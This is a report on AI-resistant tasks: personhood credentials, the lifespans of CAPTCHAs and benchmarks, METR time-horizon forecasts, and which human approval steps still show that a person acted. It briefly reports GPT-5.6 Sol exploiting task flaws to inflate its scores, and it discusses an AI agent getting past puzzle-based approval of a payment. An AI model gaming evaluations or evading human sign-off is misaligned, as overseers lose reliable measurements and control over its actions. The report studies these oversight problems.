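| Pseudonym parties: gatherings | Proposed in 2008 | – | No obvious way | Organisers invent attendees, or buyers pay real ones |
| Government documents | Varies | Over a billion people in India by 2018 | Generated faces in remote checks | Holders lend their credentials, or thieves steal them |

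### Idena's puzzles

Idena is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Every one to three weeks, all its members log in at the same time and have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows four pictures in two orders, only one of which forms a story, such as flour turning into dough and then into pancakes. Members make the puzzles from random pairs of words and decide the right answer by vote.

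The puzzles are meant to exclude programs. Everyone solves them in the same two minutes, which makes it hard for one person to validate several accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), a study of Idena's first three years, estimates from anecdotes that a few quick members manage two accounts and very few manage three.

Programs have slowly moved closer to human accuracy on the puzzles. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) puts their accuracy at 60 to 76%, compared with 95% for people and 50% for guessing. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reports 77.9% for the best single model and 85.2% for 15 models combined.

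Those scores are below the human average of 95.3%, but they could still be enough to earn a vote. A member needs 75% to become "verified" and get a vote, and a program with 77.9% accuracy would get at least nine of the first twelve puzzles right about 74% of the time. The higher status of "human" requires 92% over at least 24 puzzles. The combined models would get the 23 out of 24 needed about 11% of the time, and an average person would do so only about 69% of the time.

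The puzzles in this test came from Idena's early sessions. In August 2022 Idena began adding noise to the pictures to confuse image recognition, which may have made later puzzles harder for programs. But the models tested dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

### Members who worked for an operator

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. This claim deserves some caution because Nikulin, a coauthor, founded Idena and holds its tokens. The paper's main finding is more credible because it counts against Idena.

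Members received tokens for passing each session, typically worth $2 to $14 for at most half an hour's work. The median hourly wage was $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, according to the study. Operators there paid people in local currency to solve the puzzles, and kept the tokens and the secret keys that control the accounts. One Russian operator admitted in December 2020 to finding more than 500 people willing to do this. An Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts, and an Egyptian one shared images of children taking part.

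By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and nearly half of its rewards. Over the previous eleven months, the share of accounts outside any pool had fallen from 62% to 27%.

This 40% figure is partly inferred. The public ledger shows many accounts sending their tokens to one wallet at the same moment, but a voluntary cooperative would look the same. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that nobody advertised such cooperatives or complained about being cheated by one, which would be odd if thousands of people had joined knowingly. Two operators who together controlled about 14% of accounts also confirmed that they paid participants, so the evidence is strong for those two and weaker for the rest.

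Idena had earlier discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked up a fifth of each member's rewards, and anyone who still had the key after a sale could withdraw the money, which closed the account. A buyer also had to pass new puzzles every few weeks, so operators effectively rented accounts instead, paying the same people to come back for each session. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that other schemes should expect the same shift from buying to renting, and that a market in sold accounts may be an early stage of the problem.

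Harder puzzles would not have helped, because real people were solving them. In May 2022, after two years and nine months, Idena replaced its original rule of equal rewards for every person with a system based partly on how much money a member locks up.

### Vouching, videos and gatherings

BrightID asks people to vouch for others they know. Ford (2020) objects in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that one person can build several identities by dealing with separate groups. Someone could join once through a hiking club and again, under another name, through colleagues. Everyone who vouched would truthfully say they had met a real person. Software can look for suspicious clusters in the network of contacts, but two ordinary-looking identities don't form such a cluster.

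In Proof of Humanity, a newcomer posts a video and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. For several days, any verified member can challenge the entry. If an online court called Kleros agrees that the entry breaks the rules, the challenger wins the deposit. This gives members a reason to look for fakes, but they must still recognise them, which becomes harder as AI-generated video improves. The court has also heard a case about sock puppetry, in which one person controls accounts that appear to belong to others.

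Ford prefers to bring people together in person. He and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008. A medium-sized one would work as follows:

1. Everyone enters a room or a fenced area before a deadline, and the organisers close the entrances.
2. People leave one at a time. Each shows a code on a phone, and an organiser scans it.
3. The organisers publish the list of codes. Anyone who watched or filmed the exit can compare its length with the number of people who left.
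4. Each code serves as an anonymous token until the next party.

Parties in different cities would take place at the same time, so nobody could attend two. Attendees would need no name, document or iris scan, and an AI without a body can't walk through the exit. The main technical risk is that organisers in one city could add imaginary people to their list, so Ford wants independent witnesses and video.

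As with test centres, some people can't travel or get away from work at the set hour. A buyer could also pay people to attend and hand over their tokens, just as operators paid people to join Idena's sessions. To counter bribery and coercion, Ford suggests giving each attendee a moment of enforced privacy, as in a polling booth.

### World's iris scans

World, originally called Worldcoin, is by far the largest of the new schemes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A device called an orb photographs a person's irises and converts their patterns into a code. World compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a credential if it finds no match.

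Checking each newcomer against everyone else becomes more error-prone as a scheme grows. Suppose the scans of two strangers match by accident once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer would have a 1.8% chance of a false match with 17.9 million people enrolled, and would be almost certain to have one with eight billion enrolled. To keep each newcomer's risk below 1% with the whole world enrolled, accidental matches would have to be rarer than about one in 800 billion comparisons.

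World's orb can't detect whether someone plans to sell the credential afterwards. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a report from May 2023, two months before World's official launch, that sellers on Chinese social media were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. They also cite an allegation that the price was once $30. Neither shows how common the trade was.

One way to discourage people from buying credentials is to let the seller return to one of World's orbs, cancel the old credential and get a new one, so the buyer risks losing what they bought. World had announced this feature but apparently not released it by December 2023. It has also proposed checking the user's face on their phone each time they use the credential. But World acknowledges in its white paper that nobody can be sure what software a user's phone is running, or that the picture comes from its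 camera.

### Proving membership without giving a name

World and similar schemes rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a ring-shaped tunnel has a locked door halfway round, and every member of a club has a key. A masked visitor claims to be a member. The visitor goes in by the left or right path while the guard looks away. The guard then calls out which path the visitor must return by.

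A visitor with a key can always obey, but a visitor without one can obey only if they happened to enter by the path the guard names. Their chance of success is one in two each round and about one in a million for all twenty rounds. The guard becomes convinced that the visitor has a key but doesn't learn which member is behind the mask.

A digital credential replaces the key with a secret number and the tunnel with mathematics. In a typical design, a person's phone creates the secret when the person enrols, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. The phone can later prove to a website that it holds the secret behind one of the entries, without revealing which one.

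The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. A different site sees an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they share a user.

Someone who buys or rents the credential can produce exactly the same proof as its original holder. The credential's privacy also makes renting harder to detect. Ohlhaver and colleagues could trace Idena's operators because every transfer was public, but outsiders would struggle to do the same with credentials that nobody can link.

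### Government documents and generated faces

Governments already know who most of their citizens are, so they could issue such credentials without new biometrics. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give one to each holder of a tax number without being able to trace its use. They describe the European Union's planned digital wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential as efforts in a similar direction. Companies also offer commercial versions. In September 2026, Proof launched a credential that lets consumers verify their identity once and reuse the result at participating organisations (Singal, 2026, *Proof's VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents*).

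Much depends on how the holder enrols. If an official meets the person and examines the document, an AI can't easily take the person's place. If the person instead sends a selfie and a photo of a passport, the issuer has to tell a real face from a generated one. Enrolment then relies, like a CAPTCHA, on a task being hard for AI, and better AI can weaken it. Adler and colleagues include selfie checks and live video calls among methods that often aren't robust to highly capable AI, and urge governments to reconsider how much they trust them.

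Issuers respond with liveness checks, which look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes banking tools from World that include these checks. A liveness check can stop a printed photo, but its makers have to keep improving it as generated video improves.

World now offers three levels of verification, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026): a selfie, a government document or a visit to an orb. Each company that uses World decides which level to require, so a "verified human" may have visited an orb or only taken a selfie. A selfie is also weak evidence that somebody has enrolled only once, since accidental matches are a greater problem for faces than for irises.

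### What a second credential costs

No scheme can guarantee that each person has exactly one credential. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* therefore proposes measuring what each additional credential costs an attacker. Ideally, people would get their first credential for free and be unable to buy a second.

By this measure, even a credential that people trade can be much better than a CAPTCHA. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a price of 2.5 cents per successful CAPTCHA solution, so an attacker would pay at most $25 for the solutions needed to open a thousand forum accounts. A thousand World credentials, at the alleged $30 each, would cost $30,000. If the forum banned those credentials, the attacker would have to buy a thousand more.

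The advantage shrinks as more sites accept the same credential. A buyer who used each credential on 1,000 sites would pay 3 cents per account, about as much as for a CAPTCHA. Wide adoption makes a credential more useful to honest people but also raises its resale value. Sites could offset this by sharing lists of banned users, but unlinkable pseudonyms are designed to prevent sites from matching users across those lists.

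### The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues argue for personhood credentials as a way to limit the scale of online deception. Such deception used to need human labour, which limited how much of it there could be. AI makes fake users cheaper and more convincing. A credential would make it harder for one person to pose as ten thousand, though it wouldn't stop that person from lying. A site could also limit how much each credential holder posts or buys.

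They also argue that if fake accounts overwhelm public forums, institutions may demand a full legal identity from everyone, with a record of what each person does online. A proof that reveals only "I am a person" would preserve more privacy. This is a good argument for preferring such a proof to compulsory identification, but a weaker one for requiring it on sites that can manage with moderation and ordinary accounts.

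Critics worry that users will have to trust a promise of anonymity they can't check. Adler and colleagues reply that the mathematics should prevent anyone from tracing users, even if the issuer and the websites work together. This protection applies when a credential is used, but a biometric scheme also has to protect its enrolment data, because people can't replace an iris as they would a stolen password. World says it stores a code instead of the iris scan unless the user chooses otherwise, but INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that the system could become a critical vulnerability in the hands of an adversary.

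Personhood credentials can also exclude people. Refugees and stateless people may have no accepted document, and many people live far from an orb. Only about 1.1 million of World's 17.9 million users are in North America, though the company plans to put most residents of three large American cities within ten minutes of an orb. Adler and colleagues want several kinds of issuer, so that someone who can't or won't use one can choose another. But a person who qualifies with three issuers may get three credentials, unless the issuers coordinate or each website accepts credentials from only one issuer.

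Having several issuers would also limit the power of any single one, which matters because an issuer that refuses or cancels a credential could shut a person out of much of the internet. World is open-sourcing its protocol so that any app can use it, and in September 2026 it released a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs, according to McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*. Open code lets others inspect and copy the system, but doesn't give them a say in who gets a credential. The head of OpenAI, a leading AI company, also has a conflict of interest, having co-founded a business that sells protection against AI impostors. The case for personhood credentials endorses no particular scheme, although two of its three lead authors worked at OpenAI.

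Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that paying people to prove they are unique creates a market in those proofs. World has given its own cryptocurrency to people who enrol. A credential that came with no payment would attract fewer people who want only the money, but people would still pay for it if it gave access to concert tickets or social media accounts.

### Regulators and new uses

Regulators have acted mostly over biometric data and consent. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying people for iris scans, saying payment could distort their consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

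Other identity companies have faced similar action. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti withdrew its app after the Spanish data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometrics. Existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, and an appeal could bring the app back. A company can therefore withdraw an identity scheme from a whole country even if nobody has fooled its checks.

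Companies have found more uses for these credentials. In April 2026, World announced that Zoom planned to use its credentials against impostors on video calls, that DocuSign was testing them for signatures, and that Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States. World also introduced a tool that lets artists reserve concert tickets for verified people. These announcements give little indication of how many people use the features.

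### Lending a credential to an AI agent

People increasingly want AI agents to shop, book and fill in forms for them. A website that admits only humans would turn these agents away, but one that admits every agent couldn't limit how many each person runs. Delegation is a compromise in which a verified person authorises an agent to act under their credential. Plumb (2026) reports in *World ID expands its 'proof of human' vision for the AI era* that World announced a version of this in April, called World ID for Agents.

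Suppose a ticket site allows four tickets per person. An agent could show that it acts for a verified person, and the site would see that person's usual pseudonym. If that person sent a thousand agents, they would all share the pseudonym and could buy only four tickets between them. The site wouldn't need to tell humans from machines, so better AI wouldn't weaken the limit.

Delegation helps with what Adler and colleagues call misleading agents, which misrepresent whose interests they serve. It lets a site check that an agent has a verified person behind it and hold that person responsible for abuse through their pseudonym. But it doesn't show that the person knew what the agent was doing at the time. Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a human approved particular actions.

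Delegation could also make renting credentials easier. Idena's operators had to bring their paid members back every few weeks because a person had to solve each new set of puzzles. With delegation, an operator could persuade people to authorise an agent once, then use their credentials at any time until the authorisation expires. Short expiry dates and regular in-person checks would raise the operator's costs but would also inconvenience honest users.

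## Can the lifespan of a resistant task be predicted?

Past results support rough lifespan forecasts for only one kind of resistant task: well-specified software work that is hard because it takes people a long time. Even then, a forecast for a single task can easily be wrong by a year. Other kinds have lasted anywhere from weeks to more than a decade, and researchers haven't found a feature of a new task that reliably narrows that range.

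### The dated cases

Nineteen tasks from the five families have dates good enough to compare. "Open" means that the event had not happened at the last check, so the figure next to it is a minimum (statisticians call such a case right-censored). Where the designers gave no limit for machines, the first break is the first clear rise above the early scores.

| Family | Task | Start | First break | Parity | Retirement |
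|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | EZ-Gimpy | about 2000 | November 2002 | unknown | August 2004 |
| CAPTCHA | Yahoo's second text puzzle | August 2004 | late 2004 | unknown | unknown |
| CAPTCHA | Asirra | March 2007 | March 2008 | unknown | after April 2012 |
| CAPTCHA | reCAPTCHA v2 grids | December 2014 | 2016 | 2024, against one person | open, 9+ years |
| Game | Arimaa challenge | about 2002 | April 2015 | April 2015 | April 2015 |
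| Game | Havannah bet | 2002 | October 2012 | unknown | October 2012 |
| Benchmark | SWAG | about August 2018 | October 2018 | unknown | May 2019 |
| Benchmark | HellaSwag | May 2019 | July 2019 | March 2023 | November 2024 |
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 2020 | by June 2026 | 2025, as a contest |
| Benchmark | Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | early 2025 | no human score | October 2026, in one index |
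| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | by November 2025 | open, 20+ months | open, 20+ months |
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | March 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | open, 8+ months |
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | July 2026 | open, 8+ months | open, 8+ months |
| Exam | Anthropic's hiring test, first version | early 2024 | by May 2025 | about May 2025 | mid-2025 |
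| Exam | Anthropic's hiring test, second version | mid-2025 | by November 2025 | about November 2025 | by January 2026 |
| Exam | Anthropic's hiring test, third version | about January 2026 | open, no later report | open, no later report | open, no later report |
| Exam | ACCA's remote exams | about 2020 | unknown | unknown | March 2026 |
| Exam | Remote LSAT | May 2020 | unknown | unknown | August 2026 |
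| Personhood | Idena | August 2019 | unclear | open in 2025 tests | May 2022 |
| Personhood | World's iris scans | July 2023 | open, 3+ years | not applicable | open, 3+ years |

Of the fourteen tasks with a dated first break, all but the two games were broken within about two years. Retirement is much less regular, because it depends on what the task protects and what alternatives are available. Idena's rules ended because of paid members, while Google kept its picture grids for years after programs could solve them.

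These nineteen tasks are a biased sample of resistant tasks. They favour tasks that somebody broke, because a researcher who beats a well-known test can publish a paper about it, while a homemade puzzle on a small forum that no one ever tried to beat goes unrecorded. Prizes also distort the sample, since a task with a $2 million prize will probably be beaten sooner than an equally hard one that few people have heard of. Arimaa lasted partly because its small prize drew only a handful of serious programmers.

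Recent tasks cause a different problem, because only the short-lived ones can have ended. A test from March 2026 that has already ended can't have lasted more than nine months. Suppose that in every year since 2015, half of all new tests lasted six months and the other half six years. The tests from 2015 would have an average lifespan of just over three years. Only the short-lived half of the 2025 tests would have ended by now, with an average of six months, so lifespans would seem to have fallen sharply even though they hadn't changed.

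### Counting tasks that nobody has beaten yet

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know that each has survived so far. Survival analysis uses that partial knowledge. For each point in time, researchers calculate what share of the cases still under observation survived it, then multiply those shares together. A case is included only while it is under observation, and when it drops out, it counts as neither a success nor a failure.

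Four of the benchmarks have a human score and a usable record of parity. ARC-AGI-3 reached it after 5 months with the provider adapter, HellaSwag after 46 and ARC-AGI-1 after at most 79. ARC-AGI-2 is still short of its human score after 20 months. There are three ways to estimate the share of such tests that go two years without parity:

- Leaving out ARC-AGI-2 because it is unfinished gives two out of three, or 67%.
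- Treating it as if it had ended at 20 months gives two out of four, or 50%.
- Survival analysis gives 75%. Three of the four tests survived the fifth month, and no test that anyone was still observing ended between then and the end of the second year.

The third answer makes the best use of the data, but it rests on only four tests, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 96%. The estimate depends on the choice of harness too. With the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 is also unfinished, so none of the four tests ended within two years and the estimate rises from 75% to 100%.

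The method also assumes that a task which drops out of the data was no closer to failing than the ones that stayed. That is reasonable when a task drops out only because observation stops at today's date, but wrong when a company withdraws its puzzle because it expects the puzzle to be broken soon. Idena's original rules ended in May 2022, before programs matched people, so a study of AI should treat that date as the end of observation, not as the date AI broke the task. The third version of Anthropic's hiring test adds almost no information, because nobody has published how it has fared since January 2026.

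### Are lifespans shrinking?

Up to 2016, the time it took to first break a CAPTCHA showed no downward trend. The first breaks came after about 24, 4 and 12 months, and then after one to two years for the picture grids. The time to retirement grew from roughly four years for EZ-Gimpy to at least five for Asirra and at least nine for the grids. The newest puzzles look different, since those in *TuringSpace* had a lifespan of zero by the 1% rule.

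The two games both date from about 2002 and the two remote exams both began around 2020, so neither pair can show a trend. The two personhood schemes can't show one either, because only one of them has ended.

The time it took to first break each benchmark shows no clear trend. In order of publication, the times were 2 months, 2 months, about a year, a few weeks at most, less than 8 months and 3½ months. The evidence that lifespans are shrinking comes mainly from the three versions of ARC-AGI, where the time until a model passed 85% fell from 61 months to at most 14½ and then to just over 5. With the standard harness, no model has yet passed 85% on the third version, and one would have to do so before about June 2027 for that version to have lasted less time than the second. Anthropic's hiring test was also beaten sooner the second time, after several months instead of fifteen.

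In both series, the designer rebuilt the test after models had beaten the previous version. Each new version therefore faced stronger models from the start, and new versions of ARC-AGI also faced far more people trying to beat them. The two series are good evidence that a designer who keeps repairing the same kind of test will get less time from each repair, but they are little help in predicting how long a new kind of test will last.

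### Sixty language benchmarks

A larger and more systematic sample might show which tests last. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined whether 60 text benchmarks could still distinguish between the best models. The researchers started with 190 benchmarks that major AI companies had used in 61 reports between 2022 and 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, and added some to cover neglected types. Twenty-three people then recorded each benchmark's age, size, language and other properties.

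The study measures saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, with the statistical error expected in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²).

The error follows from the two scores and the number of questions:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n′ ].

If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is twice the expected error, S is 0.02. In the study, saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7. Unusually, n′ is the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers wanted to stop the very large ones from dominating.

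Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92% on 400 questions. If n′ is the square root of the number of questions, it is 20, the expected error is 7.8 points, R is 0.39 and S is 0.86, so the benchmark is highly saturated. Changing only n′, to the full 400, reduces the expected error to 1.7 points, raises R to 1.72 and lowers S to 0.05, which is low saturation by the study's standard. Even then, the models aren't clearly separated, because statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 times the error.

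By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The February 2026 preprint of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gave the same figure, but the final ICML conference version adds a check on the settings. Using the full number of questions hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, out of the study's five. The ranking is fairly solid, but the number of benchmarks counted as highly saturated could have been very different with other settings.

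The study looked for properties that protect a benchmark:

- Hidden test data made no detectable difference, though with only eight private benchmarks the comparison would have missed anything but a very large effect.
- Benchmarks that experts had written were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.
- Open-ended answers did no better than multiple choice.
- Multilingual benchmarks seemed to hold up better than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
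- Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula. With the same scores of 95% and 92%, a test of 40,000 questions would get an S of 0.23 instead of 0.86.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, age and size were the most consistent factors in a combined analysis of all the properties. The selection of benchmarks may have hidden part of the effect of age. Companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models all score about the same on it, so an old benchmark that still appeared in five recent reports was probably slower to saturate than most.

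These shares are also difficult to turn into lifespans. The study checked 60 benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, so it shows which were saturated by then but not when they became saturated.

The final version still names ARC-AGI as an expert-written benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three generations of OpenAI models have since scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On a test of 100 tasks, these scores would give an S of 0.97 using the square root of the number of tasks and 0.77 using the full number, both of which are high.

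### Tasks that are hard because they are long

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, can measure a task's difficulty before any model succeeds at it. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which usually falls as the tasks get longer for humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the human completion time at which this curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run. Agents typically finish several times faster than people.

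The longest horizon of any model has grown at a fairly steady rate, which makes a simple forecast possible. If the horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. A task that takes people h hours will be level with the horizon when the two are equal, so its remaining lifespan is

d × log₂(h / H).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

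These estimates use a 40-hour work week and count from Astra's release in early September 2026. A task that takes a person a working month, or 160 hours, is two doublings away, so the best model should have an even chance at it after about 7 months, in April 2027. A task that takes a working year, or 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings away, so the same should be true after about 20 months, in May 2028. For an eight-hour task the formula gives minus 8 months, so the best model should already have had an even chance at it in early 2026.

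An even chance of success may be the wrong threshold. Someone who wants to hand work to a model needs it to succeed far more often. In the list of METR's results in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon at 80% success is roughly four to ten times shorter than at 50%. That is 2 to 3.3 doublings, so an 80% success rate arrives 7 to 12 months after an even chance. Someone who wants to keep machines out has to worry about much lower success rates. The fitted curve is symmetrical when task length is plotted in doublings, so a model should reach a 20% success rate 7 to 12 months before an even chance. By the 1% rule for CAPTCHAs, the first break would come two to three years before an even chance, though nobody has tested the curve that far out.

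### How far out the forecast can be

The past year offers a rough test of the formula. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, three doublings short of a 40-hour work week. METR's original data showed a doubling every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). At that rate, the horizon would have reached a work week in 21 months, in August 2027. Astra reached that length in a little over nine months. METR's later estimate of 129 days per doubling gives nearly 13 months, which is much closer, but it was based on models released after Opus 4.5.

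Ajeya Cotra, a well-informed forecaster who now works at METR, also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already considered this guess much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The work week that Faisal reports is right around the 40-hour mark, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

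Errors in the horizon have a limited effect on the forecast because the formula uses the horizon's logarithm. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would move a forecast by only about 4 months.

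Cheating can cause a much larger error. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tasks so often that its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. This difference changes the formula's result by more than 16 months. METR did not consider any of its figures for Sol robust.

Long tasks are also scarce. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, and only 5 took people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that took at least 8 hours, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the set, and a correction that month cut some recent horizons by up to 20%. By May, just over three months after the set came into use, METR was labelling any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The November set contains much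 longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too.

Even a perfect trend would leave much uncertainty about when AI will solve any one task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A designer with a single two-hour task could not have known which group it would fall into. If the fitted curve mostly reflects such differences between tasks, most tasks that take people a working month will be solved within about 7 to 12 months of the predicted date, before or after, and a substantial minority will fall outside that range.

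### Tasks that are hard for other reasons

The formula fails when a task is hard for reasons other than its length. People solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, so the formula would have predicted that ARC-AGI-1 would be solved by the time GPT-4 appeared. But GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, scored only 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks, yet it solved only 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes.

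Anthropic's hiring test should suit the formula better, since it is software work with a time limit. The first version allowed four hours and the second two, so models should have beaten the second first. They beat it about six months after the first, because Hume had built it around the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. Based on the time horizons of the day, models should have reached two hours by August 2025 and four hours around November. Instead, they beat the two-hour version about three months late and the four-hour version about six months early. Those errors are small compared with the ones for ARC-AGI, but they are as long as the second version's working life.

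A designer can't make a task resist AI for longer by stringing short tasks together either. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. By that reasoning, 33 CAPTCHAs of 33 seconds each are still a 33-second task, even though one person would need about 18 minutes to finish them.

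Nguyen and Fithian found that, even on METR's own software tasks, doubling the human time doesn't always make a task harder by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and the formula counts them as equal. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

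Software tasks with automatic scoring are also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, those factors would add about a year and a half to a task's lifespan. The extrapolations come from a general index of AI ability, not METR's direct measurements, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. He also finds that the gap has been widening, in which case a fixed 18-month allowance would be too short.

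METR's November update adds tasks that depend on judgment, and these don't fit the formula at all. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, and it isn't obvious what human time to assign to them. According to Faisal, however, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year ago, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it.

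Sudden jumps make any forecast that extends a trend less reliable. One study measured the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out any reasoning. Based on models released up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then estimated Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The level forecast for around 2030 may therefore have arrived in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped similarly between July and September 2026.

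The doubling time itself may also be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report estimating that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. The current doubling time of 3.6 months presumably already reflects some of this speed-up. If the doubling time halved again, a task that takes a person a working year would stay resistant for about 10 months instead of 20.

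## Which approval steps in AI oversight still show that a human acted?

Companies that let AI agents do real work usually reserve some steps for people, such as approving a payment, releasing a new model or letting an agent delete a file. A solved puzzle is now poor evidence that a human took such a step. The use of a cryptographic key is better evidence that somebody with authority acted, but it doesn't show that they read the request.

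### Four things an approval may show

An approval may be meant to show up to four things:

- Presence: a human gave the approval, not a program.
- Identity: it was the right human, such as the manager responsible for the budget.
- Attention: that person looked at this particular request before agreeing to it.
- Understanding: that person knew what would happen as a result.

A person can supply some of these four things without the others. A director who approves a model's release by phone is present and is the right person, but may not have opened the test results. A junior colleague may have read every page of them but have no authority to approve anything. Approving an agent's request to open a web page might need only presence, while releasing a model needs all four.

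### One bank transfer, approved in three ways

Suppose an AI agent that handles a firm's invoices is about to send €40,000 to a supplier whose account number recently changed. The finance manager has to approve the transfer. The firm could ask the manager to solve a puzzle, press a button on a hardware key, or confirm the transfer face to face with a colleague.

| | Puzzle | Hardware key | Face to face |
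|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | only while programs fail the puzzle | yes, if someone must touch the key | yes |
| Identity | no | yes, unless someone else has the key | yes |
| Attention | to the puzzle, not the transfer | no | probably |
| Understanding | no | no | partly, depending on the questions |

A puzzle relies on being hard for AI, so it can show at most that a human was present, and it may not show even that for long. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the *TuringSpace* puzzles when they were new, and an agent trying to get one transfer approved has to succeed only once.

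A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret number and uses it to sign a request when someone presses a button, so approval depends on having the key. The signature can cover the exact amount and account number, so it can't be used to approve any other transfer. Software on the manager's computer can't press the button, so a press is good evidence that someone was present. It is weaker evidence of who that was, because an assistant who has borrowed the key and its PIN can produce the same signature. A personhood credential would be even weaker evidence of identity, since it hides which person enrolled. A key should keep working as long as its cryptography holds, however good AI becomes at puzzles.

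The key can't show whether the manager called the supplier about the new account number or pressed the button without looking. A key with its own small screen can at least display the correct amount and payee to the manager.

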